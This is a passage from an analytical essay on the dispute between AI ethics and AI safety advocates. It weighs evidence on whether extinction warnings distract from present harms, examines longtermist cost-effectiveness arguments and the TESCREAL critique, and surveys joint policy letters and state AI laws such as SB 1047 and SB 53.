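| Existential risks: capability | 1 (1 to 5) | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 (1 to 5) | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 (1 to 10) | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Immediate risks: capability | 1 (1 to 5) | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 (1 to 5) | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 (1 to 10) | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Immediate risks: likelihood | 2 (1 to 10) | +0.36 | 0.37 |
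| | 3 (1 to 10) | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Immediate risks: impact | 2 (1 to 10) | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 (1 to 10) | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. Most ratings for immediate risks also rose slightly, when they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from those risks. Whichever headlines people read, they thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the two kinds of harm about equal in impact.

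One result does point towards distraction. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Study 3 did not reproduce it, though the P value reported there implies that the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. The measures also differed, since each person in Study 2 rated one randomly chosen statement about immediate harms, while those in Study 3 rated all of them. Hoes and Gilardi's conclusion that they found no consistent evidence of distraction is fair, and more cautious than their title.

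A rating scale also lets someone score both kinds of risk at nine out of ten without deciding which deserves more money. The first two studies did ask people to rank risks and to sign a petition for responsible AI development, which comes closer to a choice, but the test of distraction relies on the ratings. The experiments measured reactions to five headlines, not to years of coverage. We also can't infer from them what happens in legislatures or budgets, since voters may worry about biased software as much as ever while their representatives work on something else.

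A survey of 82 students, summarised by BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, also found no sign that concern about safety reduces concern about bias. Students who worried more about AI safety tended to worry more about bias too, with a correlation of 0.28, and those who answered questions about safety first gave more support to policies against bias. Because the sample was so small, the survey adds little to the larger experiments.

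As a claim about what people say they fear, then, the distraction claim is probably false, at least for brief exposure to the news.

### News coverage and searches

In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) studied English-language news from six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to find 12,385 articles that reported a negative effect of AI and to sort the effects into seven categories. An article could fall into more than one category.

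Among the American articles, 37 per cent dealt with social, economic or environmental harm, 31 per cent with malicious use, and 20 per cent with discrimination and toxic content. The share for the safety and failures of AI systems was also 20 per cent. That category includes ordinary unreliability as well as loss of control, so extinction must have had a smaller share. Within it, right-leaning outlets tended to cover mass harm and extinction, while left-leaning outlets tended to cover chatbots whose safeguards break easily.

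These figures make it hard to claim that extinction dominated the news. But Allaham and colleagues give only totals for the whole period, which can't show whether other stories were displaced as warnings of extinction increased. They also collected fewer than a fifth of the articles they had identified, partly because many were behind paywalls.

An observational comparison made at the end of 2023, which Häggström cites, gives some evidence of how attention changed after the pause letter and the extinction statement. Google searches for well-known people and organisations in AI ethics mostly held steady or increased. Critics such as Emily Bender and Meredith Whittaker gained Twitter followers faster than before. In a statistical model of the search data, extra interest in existential risk was associated with slightly more interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against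 biased software, and slightly less in copyright. For most other topics, the effect was indistinguishable from zero.

The model assumes that nothing unmeasured drove interest in both subjects, which is unlikely in the months after ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released. "Copyright" is also a poor search term here, since most people who search for it are not thinking about AI. Bender may have gained followers because she was arguing publicly about extinction, in which case the attention went to the argument and not necessarily to people harmed by software. Nearly all these indicators measure amounts of attention, so they could rise while the share going to present harms fell.

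Little evidence supports the claim that warnings of extinction reduced the amount of press coverage of present harms. The warnings may well have reduced present harms' share of coverage, but nobody has measured this properly.

### Research money and talent

The same comparison found that organisations working on present harms could still get grants after the spring of 2023. In August 2023, for example, the Ford Foundation renewed its support for the Algorithmic Justice League and DAIR, with more money per year than before. However, foundations take months to approve a grant, so these decisions may reflect priorities set before the warnings became famous.

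It would be more useful to know what the people who now fund or research extinction risk would otherwise have done. Many who came from effective altruism would probably have turned to global health or pandemics rather than biased hiring software. A greater worry for AI ethics is that computer science students who care about AI's effects on society and could enter either field may choose safety if it offers more jobs and better funding. Testing this would require following such students for several years and comparing departments with and without safety funding. The 2023 indicators can't rule out a gradual shift of this kind, but they make a sudden collapse of support for AI ethics implausible.

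### Legislators' time

Concern about existential risk has reached politicians. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cites the international summit that British prime minister Rishi Sunak convened in 2023, and SB 1047, a bill passed by the California legislature in 2024 and aimed largely at hypothetical existential risks.

The summit is the clearest case of a lopsided agenda. Of its four round tables on risks, three covered topics related to existential risk and only one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers explained that national governments and existing international processes were better placed to deal with bias and disinformation. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, find this reasonable because climate summits likewise prioritise global warming over air pollution. The comparison works only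 if someone does deal with bias and disinformation nationally.

In the United States, the federal government addressed present harms for a while. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. Swoboda and colleagues also point to California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047. He objected that SB 1047 might burden the state's companies and that, by concentrating on the largest models, it overlooked smaller, specialised ones that could do as much damage.

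The deepfake laws show that a legislature can deal with both kinds of risk in the same session. But the veto is weaker evidence than it looks, because legislators had already spent time on SB 1047. We would need to know which other AI bills failed that year and whether they failed for lack of time.

Evidence from other states goes against the distraction claim. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) read the reports of all 18 state AI committees that had published one. These committees advise legislators and governors. Discrimination appeared in 61 per cent of the reports. Although 48 per cent of the research papers used for comparison discussed AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones, none of the reports did, so fear of such AI is very unlikely to have kept these committees from considering discrimination.

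Most of the reports still left out some present harms. Only 16 per cent mentioned environmental damage, against 38 per cent of the papers, and only 16 per cent mentioned the concentration of power, against 41 per cent of the papers. Migineishvili and colleagues also found that the reports discussed the benefits of AI in much more depth than its risks. In agriculture, for example, the committees listed benefits but no risks. If anything drew these committees' attention away from present harms, it was more likely enthusiasm for AI than fear of extinction.

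The committees reported before the incidents of summer 2026, and a single set of reports can't show a trend. The total number of laws also isn't fixed, since states had enacted one AI-related law by 2016 and more than 131 by 2024. Existential risk can take up most of the agenda at a particular meeting, as it did at the British summit. But there is no good evidence that concern about it has reduced the number of laws on present harms, though few people have looked.

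### The argument in steps

Swoboda and colleagues present the distraction claim as a formal argument. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. They are therefore not neutral, but readers can check each step of their reasoning.

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they advocate self-regulation, lets companies frame public debate around future risks, and leads politicians to concentrate on future AI.
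2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harm that AI does today.
3. So it distracts from that harm.

For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would take attention from present harms. Funding for generative AI increased almost eightfold between 2022 and 2023, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the funding and the fear. Executives are prominent in the debate, but tobacco and energy executives also dominated discussions of their industries, usually by playing risks down. Companies also respond to present harms that threaten their brands, as Google did in 2024 when it withdrew an image generator that had produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures.

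They also reject the second premise as it stands, because attention is not always zero-sum, but they concede that some trade-offs are real. For example, someone worried about bias may want developers to clean a model's training data, while someone worried about loss of control may consider that a waste of effort.

Their case is strong against anyone who treats distraction as an established fact, but weaker as an argument that distraction does not happen. Even if executives would have been powerful anyway, talk of extinction may have given them a further advantage. A critic also needs only one of the four effects, since any of them could take attention from present harms.

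Häggström noticed that people in AI ethics often ask people in AI safety to stop talking about extinction, while people in AI safety hardly ever object to work on bias. He had expected each side to accuse the other of taking all the attention. But this asymmetry may be weak evidence about whether concern about extinction draws attention from present harms. Safety was the side gaining publicity in 2023, so it had less to complain about. People who take extinction seriously can also believe that bias is real, whereas anyone who thinks extinction is a fantasy has reason to resent time spent on it.

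Whether a shift of attention counts as a distraction depends partly on how large the risks are. Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. As a crude upper limit for a risk to the whole species, he suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in ten million flights. He thinks Nature's editors should not have dismissed the risk from AI, because they could not have known it was anywhere near that low. His principle is a good reason to keep some people working on extinction risk, but it doesn't tell us how many, and he accepts that time and money are limited. If the danger is real, it may be right to shift some attention to it from present harms, even though this would leave the people who suffer those harms worse off.

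### Who gets consulted

The critics' best reply to this evidence is that they mainly worry about what politicians do, not what the public fears. They think the damage happens when politicians decide whom to invite and what to regulate. As in Gebru's charge of regulatory capture, a senator who fears extinction turns to the people who build the most powerful models, and staff then draft a bill that applies only to those models. The bill does not cover software that rejects job applicants, and the applicants never get to speak. This could happen even if voters cared about discrimination as much as ever.

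Several critics make parts of this argument. Nature's editorial complained that talk of doomsday lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. In Scientific American, critics accused corporate laboratories of publishing reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios", and called companies' 2023 voluntary commitments to President Biden toothless. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms. It also points out that Hoes and Gilardi's experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

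The critics are right that surveys can't answer this objection and that companies get more than their share of invitations. New Jersey's committee said the state should prioritize underserved communities, but of the 35 outside participants who informed its work, 19 came from industry, 11 from universities and 3 from civic groups.

But this can happen without any talk of extinction. Industry and government were central to most of the committees, and none of the committees' reports mentioned AI with goals of its own. Companies seem to get invited because they have money, lobbyists and technical staff, and because officials hope for economic growth. Warnings of extinction might make the imbalance worse. To find out, someone could compare the witness lists of hearings on catastrophic risk with those of other hearings on AI, and check whether the bills that followed covered ordinary software.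 Until then, this version of the distraction claim is plausible but unproven, and people in AI safety should take it more seriously than the other versions.

The concern about attention is also a reason to be careful about a shared public message, since a campaign that prominently features famous AI executives may help them get the next invitation from officials. It is less of an obstacle to a shared policy demand, because a single reporting law covering both biased hiring software and loss of control would need one place on the legislative calendar instead of two. When officials invite safety groups, those groups could ask them to hear from rejected job applicants as well, or give the applicants some of their own time.

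## Disagreement over whose interests count

People who agree about what AI can do, how fast it is improving and how likely each disaster is could still disagree about how to spend a billion dollars, and better tests of AI systems would not settle that disagreement. Someone who counts the interests of everyone who might ever live may want to spend the money on making human extinction slightly less likely. Someone who cares most about who is wronging whom may prefer to pay for lawyers and investigators to help people whom governments and employers have harmed with faulty software.

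### The argument for strong longtermism

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, defend longtermism in its strong form, and count anything more than about a century away as the far future. Simplified, their reasoning is:

1. A person's wellbeing matters equally whenever she lives.
2. A vast number of people may live in the future.
3. We can slightly raise the chance that they will exist, or that their lives will go well.
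4. Because there are so many of them, even a slight rise outweighs the most good we could do for people today.

Their benchmark for helping people today is insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life from malaria for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. For the future they try several population figures, the lowest of which is ten billion people per century for a million years, or 10<sup>14</sup> lives. They assume at least a 0.1 per cent chance that AI causes a catastrophe as bad as extinction in the coming century, and that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent one in a hundred such catastrophes. The expected benefit of the $1 billion is then

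0.001 × 0.01 × 10<sup>14</sup> = 10<sup>9</sup> lives,

which is 100 lives per $100, or 4,000 times as many as bednets save. Their main estimate of the future population is 10<sup>24</sup>, which allows for settlements in space and conscious software. It gives a trillion lives per $100.

### Objections to each step

Many people think we owe more to our contemporaries than to future generations. Even a discount of 1 per cent a year would make a life a thousand years from now count for about one 20,000th of a life today. Greaves and MacAskill admit that a modest discount would defeat their argument. They reply that almost all moral philosophers reject discounting lives merely because they come later, though only 38 per cent of the economists in one survey of specialists agreed. They also doubt that loyalty to our own generation could justify a large enough discount.

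Another objection is that nobody is worse off for never having existed. Thornley's *Summary* of the paper describes this as caring about "making lives good but not about making good lives". On this view, extinction is terrible for the people it kills, but the missing generations don't add to the loss. Greaves and MacAskill answer that AI could also produce a populous future full of bad lives. A dictator could use AI police to prevent every rebellion, then hand power to an AI that shares his goals and never dies. This is a good reply, but it relies on a danger other than extinction, so anyone persuaded only by this reply should worry more about who controls AI than about whether humanity survives.

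The size of the future is also disputed. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) accepts for the sake of argument that all future lives count, but points out that if we avert one catastrophe, humanity still has to survive all the others. Many longtermists put existential risk in this century at 15 to 20 per cent. If it stayed at 20 per cent in every century, humanity could expect only about four more centuries after this one. With ten billion people in each, that is 40 billion lives instead of 100 trillion, and $100 spent on AI safety would save 0.04 lives, not many more than the same money would save if spent on bednets.

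Thorstad uses the example of spending to prevent pandemics. In one model, the cost of saving a year of life rises from $18–$50 to $7,100–$20,000 once he includes a 20 per cent risk per century from all causes. If the total risk is 1 per cent, the cost hardly changes. The more dangerous someone expects every future century to be, the weaker their longtermist reason to prevent any particular catastrophe. Longtermists can reply that risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. That would restore the enormous numbers, but it requires a forecast covering thousands of centuries.

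Even if the numbers are right, it may be wrong to act on them. Greaves and MacAskill imagine a choice between saving a thousand people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a thousand times as many people on average, yet it seems at least permissible to save the thousand. They think this is one of the most likely ways their argument could fail. They reply that a society that spends $1 billion on AI safety has about a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, and that people sensibly wear cycle helmets against much smaller risks. They concede that this is less convincing for a single donor, whose $10,000 might have a one-in-ten-billion chance of making the difference.

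Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from Anti-Aggregative Moral Views*, challenges the practice of adding up different people's claims. Some moral theories hold that many tiny claims cannot together outweigh one person's very strong claim. A child who will die without a bednet has a very strong claim, while each future person's prospects would improve only minutely. Greaves and MacAskill answer that a Briton in the Second World War could have had a duty to fight even though each person he protected gained very little from his enlisting. But they grant that none of their examples involves giving up the chance to save many identified people.

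Wilkinson argues in *How to neglect the long term* that rejecting longtermism on moral grounds alone creates severe theoretical problems, and that objections about the facts are more promising. Thorstad's calculation supports the second claim, because it removes most of the longtermist advantage without disputing anyone's ethics. Defenders also limit what the argument covers. Greaves and Tarsney write in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (2023) that the standard case concerns small sets of risks and choices. Greaves and MacAskill deny that the argument could justify atrocities, on the grounds that some moral prohibitions hold, or very nearly hold, whatever is at stake.

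### The TESCREAL critique

Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres, a philosopher who spent years in the longtermist movement, object to longtermism partly because of its intellectual origins. In a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, they group it with six other ideologies as the "TESCREAL bundle". The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

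Torres explains the less familiar terms in *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, published in Truthdig. Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance human beings radically, and the extropians of the early 1990s were their first organised movement. Singularitarians expect AI to improve itself until it far surpasses humans. Modern cosmists hope to settle space and re-engineer the universe. Rationalists try to train themselves to reason better. Torres calls transhumanism the backbone of the bundle and says it grew out of eugenics. Early eugenicists wanted to improve the population by controlling who had children, and some later imagined a superior species that would replace humanity. From the 1970s, genetic engineering offered new ways to pursue the same goal.

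DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* presents the paper's main claim, that this tradition supplies much of the moral motive for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do almost any mental task. Gebru and Torres argue that transhumanism descends from eugenics, that the other ideologies share ideas and members with it, and that people who hold these ideologies have founded or funded leading AI companies. In their account, the old contempt for supposedly inferior people survives among this group, so the systems they build harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while talk of "safety" protects the builders from blame. Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers should instead build systems for well-defined tasks, a recommendation Jaiswal (2025) also draws out in *The TESCREAL Bundle*.

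An idea's origins don't show whether it is true. Karl Pearson was a eugenicist, but auditors can use the chi-squared test he invented to check hiring software for racial discrimination. Origins can still suggest where to look for problems. Torres says that discriminatory attitudes kept turning up in the movement's writings, and that several leading longtermists had approvingly cited Charles Murray, an author known for his claims about race and intelligence. If so, critics have good reason to distrust those longtermists' judgement about whose lives matter. To connect these attitudes to policy, critics would also have to show that the attitudes changed some decision, such as which harms a company tested for.

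The bundle is also a poor guide to people's views on AI policy. Torres includes both the "doomers", who think AGI will probably kill everyone, and the accelerationists, who think it probably won't and want to build it faster. The two groups may agree on what an ideal future looks like, but they want opposite laws. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) warns that critics of AGI, including Gebru and Torres, risk treating their target as more uniform than it is.

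Gebru and Torres's evidence is mainly about prominent thinkers, founders and funders, so it doesn't show how many of the people who test models or study how they work hold these views. Globaia, which has published a digest of the paper, notes that many people working on AI don't realize how close they are to the ideologies, and that the paper's claim is about what drives the race to build AGI. That claim could be true even if most safety researchers had never heard of cosmism.

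Two parts of the critique don't depend on the history. The first is about numbers. DAIR wrote in 2023 that longtermists hope for "trillions of digital people", and Greaves and MacAskill do include such beings in their main estimate. In a total of 10<sup>24</sup> lives, everyone alive today makes up less than one part in a hundred trillion. People who already struggle to get officials to notice them have reason to fear a method of counting that gives them almost no weight. The second part, the advice to build systems for well-defined tasks, also has an engineering argument for it, because we can write tests for a machine that reads X-rays but hardly for one that is supposed to do any task. Somebody who fears losing control of AI could accept that argument without having any opinion about eugenics.

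A critic who accepts the whole charge has good reason not to join an organisation led by longtermists. She could still support a law that some longtermists also support, as long as the law does not rank people the way she fears.

### Harm as a product of unequal power

Many people in AI ethics care less about the total amount of good than about who has power over whom. Gebru told Truthdig's audience that effective altruism had bothered her from the start because it made things abstract, when she wanted people to connect with those around them. People on her side of the debate think AI systems do harm largely because those who build and buy them don't suffer the consequences.

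DAIR's reply to the pause letter cites immigrants who face "digital border walls" and women forced to wear specific clothing. More accurate software would not help them. If the police want to punish a woman for what she wears, a camera that recognises her face every time is worse for her than one that often fails. An engineer who saw only a technical fault would fix the camera, but an advocate of justice would ask why the police have it and whether the woman can challenge them.

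There are two reasons for letting the people affected decide. They know things the designers don't, such as what happens to a family when a computer stops its benefits. They may also have a right to refuse what others want to do to them, whatever they know. A company can learn what people know by interviewing them before it builds its product, but to respect a right to refuse, it would also have to let them block the product.

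Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared research papers and found that concern about people's lack of recourse against automated decisions belonged mostly to AI ethics, and that methods involving the people affected were almost entirely absent from AI safety. The fields come closest on aligning AI with human values. In some papers that confront AI safety, ethics researchers ask whether disputed values can be combined into a single target. If they can't be, somebody has to choose whose values the machine follows, and safety researchers can't treat that choice as a technical detail.

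The rule that those affected should decide is hard to apply when they disagree, as they often do. Free translation software may put a translator out of work and help a refugee talk to a doctor, and the rule doesn't settle whose interests should prevail. It also provides no way to compare harms of different sizes. If a regulator has the money to prevent either ten cases of discrimination or an accident that would kill a thousand people, but not both, the fact that nobody intended the accident is a poor reason to let it happen.

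Harms that have not happened yet are the hardest case. Their victims can't complain or testify, and some haven't been born. A process that considers only documented injuries would come too late for any disaster that kills most of the people who could testify about it. Defenders of such a process can reply that those who speak for imaginary victims tend to be powerful people with something to sell, and that requiring a documented injury protects us from invented harms. This is a sensible reason to ask for strong evidence, but it doesn't justify ignoring future victims.

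People in AI ethics already count some future victims. They object to the environmental damage of training large models, and as Greaves and MacAskill observe, almost all the expected harm from climate change will fall on people who are not yet born. People who hold a justice-based view can also object to a risk before anyone is hurt. If a company exposes eight billion people to a 1 per cent chance of death without asking them, it wrongs them by imposing that risk.

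### If catastrophe is close

Longtermists need to count future generations because the catastrophe might be far in the future or very unlikely. If it is neither, the people now alive are reason enough to act. The table repeats Greaves and MacAskill's calculation but counts only the eight billion people alive today. It keeps their assumption that spending $1 billion would prevent the catastrophe in 1% of the cases where it would otherwise happen, and supposes that the catastrophe would come soon enough to kill nearly everyone now alive.

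| Chance of an AI catastrophe that kills everyone | Expected lives saved by $1 billion | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 80,000 | $12,500 |
| 0.3% | 240,000 | about $4,200 |
| 1% | 800,000 | $1,250 |
| 10% | 8 million | $125 |

Bednets save a life for about $4,000, so AI safety is the better buy once the risk is slightly above 0.3 per cent. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction within ten years is 10 per cent can make AI safety her priority without longtermism, because concern for people alive today is enough. A critic therefore has to dispute her forecast or her belief that the money would help, because refuting longtermism leaves her argument intact.

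The second belief deserves as much suspicion as the first. Greaves and MacAskill say there is no hard quantitative evidence about how well AI safety spending works, and that their argument depends on the field being neglected, as it was in 2021. If $1 billion prevented only one catastrophe in ten thousand, every cost in the table would be a hundred times higher, and bednets would be more cost-effective even at a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe.

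Longtermism still affects how much people should be willing to give up. Suppose a fifty-year delay in building advanced AI would cut the risk of extinction from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. A longtermist who expects a vast future would probably accept the delay. Someone who counts only people now alive would have to consider that many of them will die during it, perhaps of diseases that the AI would have helped to cure. The two could campaign together for safeguards that require little sacrifice but disagree about a long ban.

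### What they would still dispute

Even people who agreed on the forecast would disagree about who should decide. Someone who mainly wants to lower the risk may want a small group of experts to approve new models, because the evidence is technical and publishing it could help attackers. On the justice-based view, experts can estimate a risk, but the people who would bear it should decide whether it is worth taking. A public body could decide with expert advice, though the public can't judge that body's work if most of the evidence is secret.

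They would also disagree about who should bear the burden of making AI safe. The traumatised workers who filter chatbots' output for the companies already bear some of it. A longtermist need not approve of this, since Greaves and MacAskill's argument applies only when acting on it violates no serious moral constraint. She could insist on decent pay and medical care, but she would treat these as limits on a project with a different purpose. An advocate of justice would want the workers to help decide whether and how the companies do this work.

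The deepest disagreement is about what counts as success. If researchers solved alignment, the most capable AI would do exactly what its owners want, and extinction would no longer be a danger. If five people owned that AI, anyone who worried only about loss of control could still celebrate, but Gebru would see the concentration of power she has warned about.

Longtermists have reason to be alarmed too, since the dictator with the AI police is one of Greaves and MacAskill's examples of a lasting catastrophe. Whether they stay alarmed depends on what the owners want. If the five owners are kind and make everyone healthy and rich for a million years, total wellbeing would be very high. On the justice-based view, the arrangement would still be badly wrong, because nobody else chose it and nobody can end it.

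Both groups could therefore oppose a takeover by a tyrant. A joint organisation would find it harder to agree on a proposal to make the most capable AI safe by putting all of it under the control of one well-meaning government.

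## Policies both groups support, and policies that divide them

An organisation can go years without deciding whose interests count most, but every few months someone asks it to sign a letter about a bill. Three documents from 2025 and 2026 list every organisation that signed, so we can see what each one supported and alongside which others.

Two of the three documents are letters to Congress against pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. More than 200 organisations signed the first, Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025). The second, Check My Ads' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*, opposes a draft bill from June 2026. The third document, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), is a set of more than thirty principles that a coalition published in March 2026.

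Three ethics institutes signed the 2025 letter: DAIR, Data & Society, and the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of AI companies. Two safety organisations, Encode and the Alliance for Secure AI, also signed it. AI Now, Data & Society and the Alliance signed the 2026 letter too. The Future of Life Institute, Encode, the Alliance and PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the most advanced AI development, signed the declaration, but none of the three ethics institutes did.

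An organisation's absence from a letter proves little about its position, because it may have heard about the letter too late, have a rule against joint letters, or prefer to write its own. The Center for AI Safety is on none of the three lists of organisations, but four people who gave it as their affiliation signed the declaration as individuals.

AI Now has also published a toolkit for people who oppose new data centres. One part of it, *Fight Federal Preemption to Preserve Local and State Authority over AI Regulation*, connects that cause to the fight over state AI laws.

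| Measure | Safety organisations | Ethics organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits or oversight | The Future of Life Institute, Encode and PauseAI support them in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* | AI Now and Data & Society call federal rules on audits legitimate in the letter from Check My Ads |
| Liability for harm | The same three support it in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* | AI Now, DAIR and Data & Society support it in the letter from Demand Progress |
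| Disclosure of training data | *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* has a right to delete one's own data, but no duty to publish the rest | AI Now and Data & Society defend California's transparency laws in the letter from Check My Ads |
| Federal pre-emption of state AI laws | Encode and the Alliance for Secure AI oppose it in the letter from Demand Progress | AI Now, DAIR and Data & Society oppose it in the same letter from Demand Progress |
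| Ban on superintelligence until it is safe | The Future of Life Institute, Encode and PauseAI support it in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* | No mention in the letters from Demand Progress and Check My Ads |
| Limits on data centres | No mention in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* | AI Now wants states and towns to keep their authority, according to the toolkit from the AI Now Institute |

Nobody in the table opposes a measure that the other group wants, partly because people who draft a joint letter leave out whatever would lose them signatures. Disputes are easier to find in the details of how each measure would work.

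### Why the same measure can split them

Both groups want independent audits, but for different purposes. An auditor looking for discrimination needs an employer's records of who applied and who got hired. An auditor looking for dangerous abilities needs access to a model before its release, and may want to keep the results confidential. A law can require both kinds of audit, but a regulator with money to enforce only one has to choose. Either kind does little good if the company picks and pays its own auditor.

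The two groups probably agree most on liability. The declaration's signatories want developers and deployers to be legally liable for defects, for misrepresenting what a system can do, and for inadequate safety controls. They also want time limits on lawsuits that allow for harms that emerge slowly, and criminal penalties for executives responsible for catastrophic harm or for prohibited products aimed at children. Most people in AI ethics could accept nearly all of that. But one endorser, the Project Liberty Institute, noted that some of the liability provisions would need more detail before they could become policy.

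Disclosure of training data matters more to AI ethics than to AI safety. An artist wants to know whether a company trained a model on her pictures, and an ethics researcher wants to know which groups of people are missing from a dataset of faces. A safety researcher may want to know whether a model was trained on material about dangerous viruses, but publishing a list of those sources would also help anyone looking for them. A confidential report to a regulator would satisfy the safety researcher, but it wouldn't tell the artist whether her pictures were used.

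Neither group has an obvious reason to oppose protection for whistleblowers, since each has seen insiders suffer for speaking up. Doug Fiefia, a Republican Utah legislator, proposed a law that would protect employees who disclose problems and require AI companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents. He withdrew it in 2026 but plans to bring it back, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). The two groups would probably disagree about which disclosures should be protected. A law that covered only warnings of catastrophe would not help an employee in Gebru's position, who wants to publish a paper on bias.

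Computing thresholds divide the groups more sharply. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, covers only developers who train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A chip that performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would take about 3,200 years to perform that many, and 10,000 such chips would take nearly four months. In an afternoon, the same chip might train software that ranks job applicants, using several million times fewer operations.

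The threshold is a sensible way to identify the models that most worry safety groups, because developers only train such models deliberately. It also spares small firms. But it would miss most firms that make hiring software, as would the loss-of-control rule in the incident-reporting example.

Licensing raises a different problem because it could make large companies more powerful. Under a licence, a company needs permission before it trains or releases a model. The declaration's signatories ask for something close to this when they call for review before anyone develops highly autonomous systems that are not obviously controllable. A regulator could then refuse a dangerous model, and fewer people could misuse one. But suppose an application costs $20 million in tests and legal fees. That is 0.1 per cent of a year's revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, and half the revenue of a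 start-up that earns $40 million. The start-up gives up, which leaves the large company with less competition.

Many people in AI ethics consider this concentration of power a harm in itself. Fakti.bg reports that Gebru won a Right Livelihood Award in 2026 for criticising it. The declaration's signatories also oppose AI monopolies, but they don't explain how to require strict permits without creating monopolies. Governments could charge fees in proportion to revenue or pay for small firms' tests, though either would make the law more complicated.

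The same conflict comes up over open-weight models, whose developers publish the numbers that make the model work so that anyone can run and alter it. People worried about misuse point out that users can remove the safeguards and that nobody can recall the model once it is released. People worried about corporate power answer that outsiders can inspect an open model and use it without asking a large company for permission. Both claims are true. The declaration has no principle on open weights, which may have helped it win signatures.

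People near a proposed data centre worry about electricity bills, water and noise, and AI Now gives them arguments against it. A safety group that wants to slow down AI could support a national limit on data centres, since large models need a great deal of computing, but have little interest in a local one. If a company blocked in one county builds in another, it can still finish its model on schedule. If it builds abroad, inspectors may find it harder to check what it trains there.

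Religion Watch's *On/File* (2026) reports that in July 2026, Nobel laureates at a meeting hosted by the Vatican signed a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons. The signatories would ban AI designed to be able to control weapons of mass destruction. People in AI ethics are unlikely to object to keeping AI away from nuclear weapons. But the ban doesn't address the surveillance of migrants that DAIR has complained about, and requiring a human in charge wouldn't help migrants much if that human is the border guard.

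### From SB 1047 to the transparency laws

California's SB 1047 was the first big attempt to turn AI safety concerns into American law. In 2024 State Senator Scott Wiener proposed requiring developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, be able to shut their models down, and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or comparable damage. The bill also protected whistleblowers and proposed a public computing cluster for researchers and small companies.

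Its three sponsors were the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, Encode, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic inequality. Encode has worked on both safety and ethics issues. Sneha Revanur founded it in 2020 while campaigning against a California ballot measure that would have used algorithmic risk scores to help decide who stayed in jail before trial.

The bill's sponsors shared a demand and wanted to build a public computing cluster. They could agree partly because the bill resembled the council bargain described earlier. The cluster would do nothing to prevent a catastrophe, but it gave people who worry about concentrated power a reason to vote for the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Anthropic thought that, after amendments, its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Newsom vetoed it.

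Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, which passed. It requires less of companies, mainly that the largest developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York followed with the RAISE Act, which Assembly member Alex Bores wrote and which takes effect in January 2027. Check My Ads groups Illinois' SB 315 with these two as transparency laws for the most advanced models.

The signatories of that letter, including AI Now and Data & Society, were asked to consider these laws only as part of a federal package. They called some of the package's additions legitimate, including state enforcement and federal authority to write rules on audits, but objected that the package "would not require a single company to actually make its product safe". One would expect the same objection from a safety group. So these two ethics institutes regard transparency about the largest models as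 worth having, but too weak. Endorsing part of a law in a letter about something else is much less than campaigning for it.

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was closer to the traditional concerns of AI ethics. It dealt with algorithmic discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing, and applied to systems of any size.

### The fight over state laws

The largest coalition formed to protect state laws of both kinds. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill. AI Now's directors, Kak and Myers-West, argued against it by pointing to present harms, writing that it would leave "everyday people, workers, and children exposed" while protecting the industry's worst companies. Seventeen Republican governors also opposed it, according to the ACLU, a civil liberties organisation. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove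 the moratorium from the bill.

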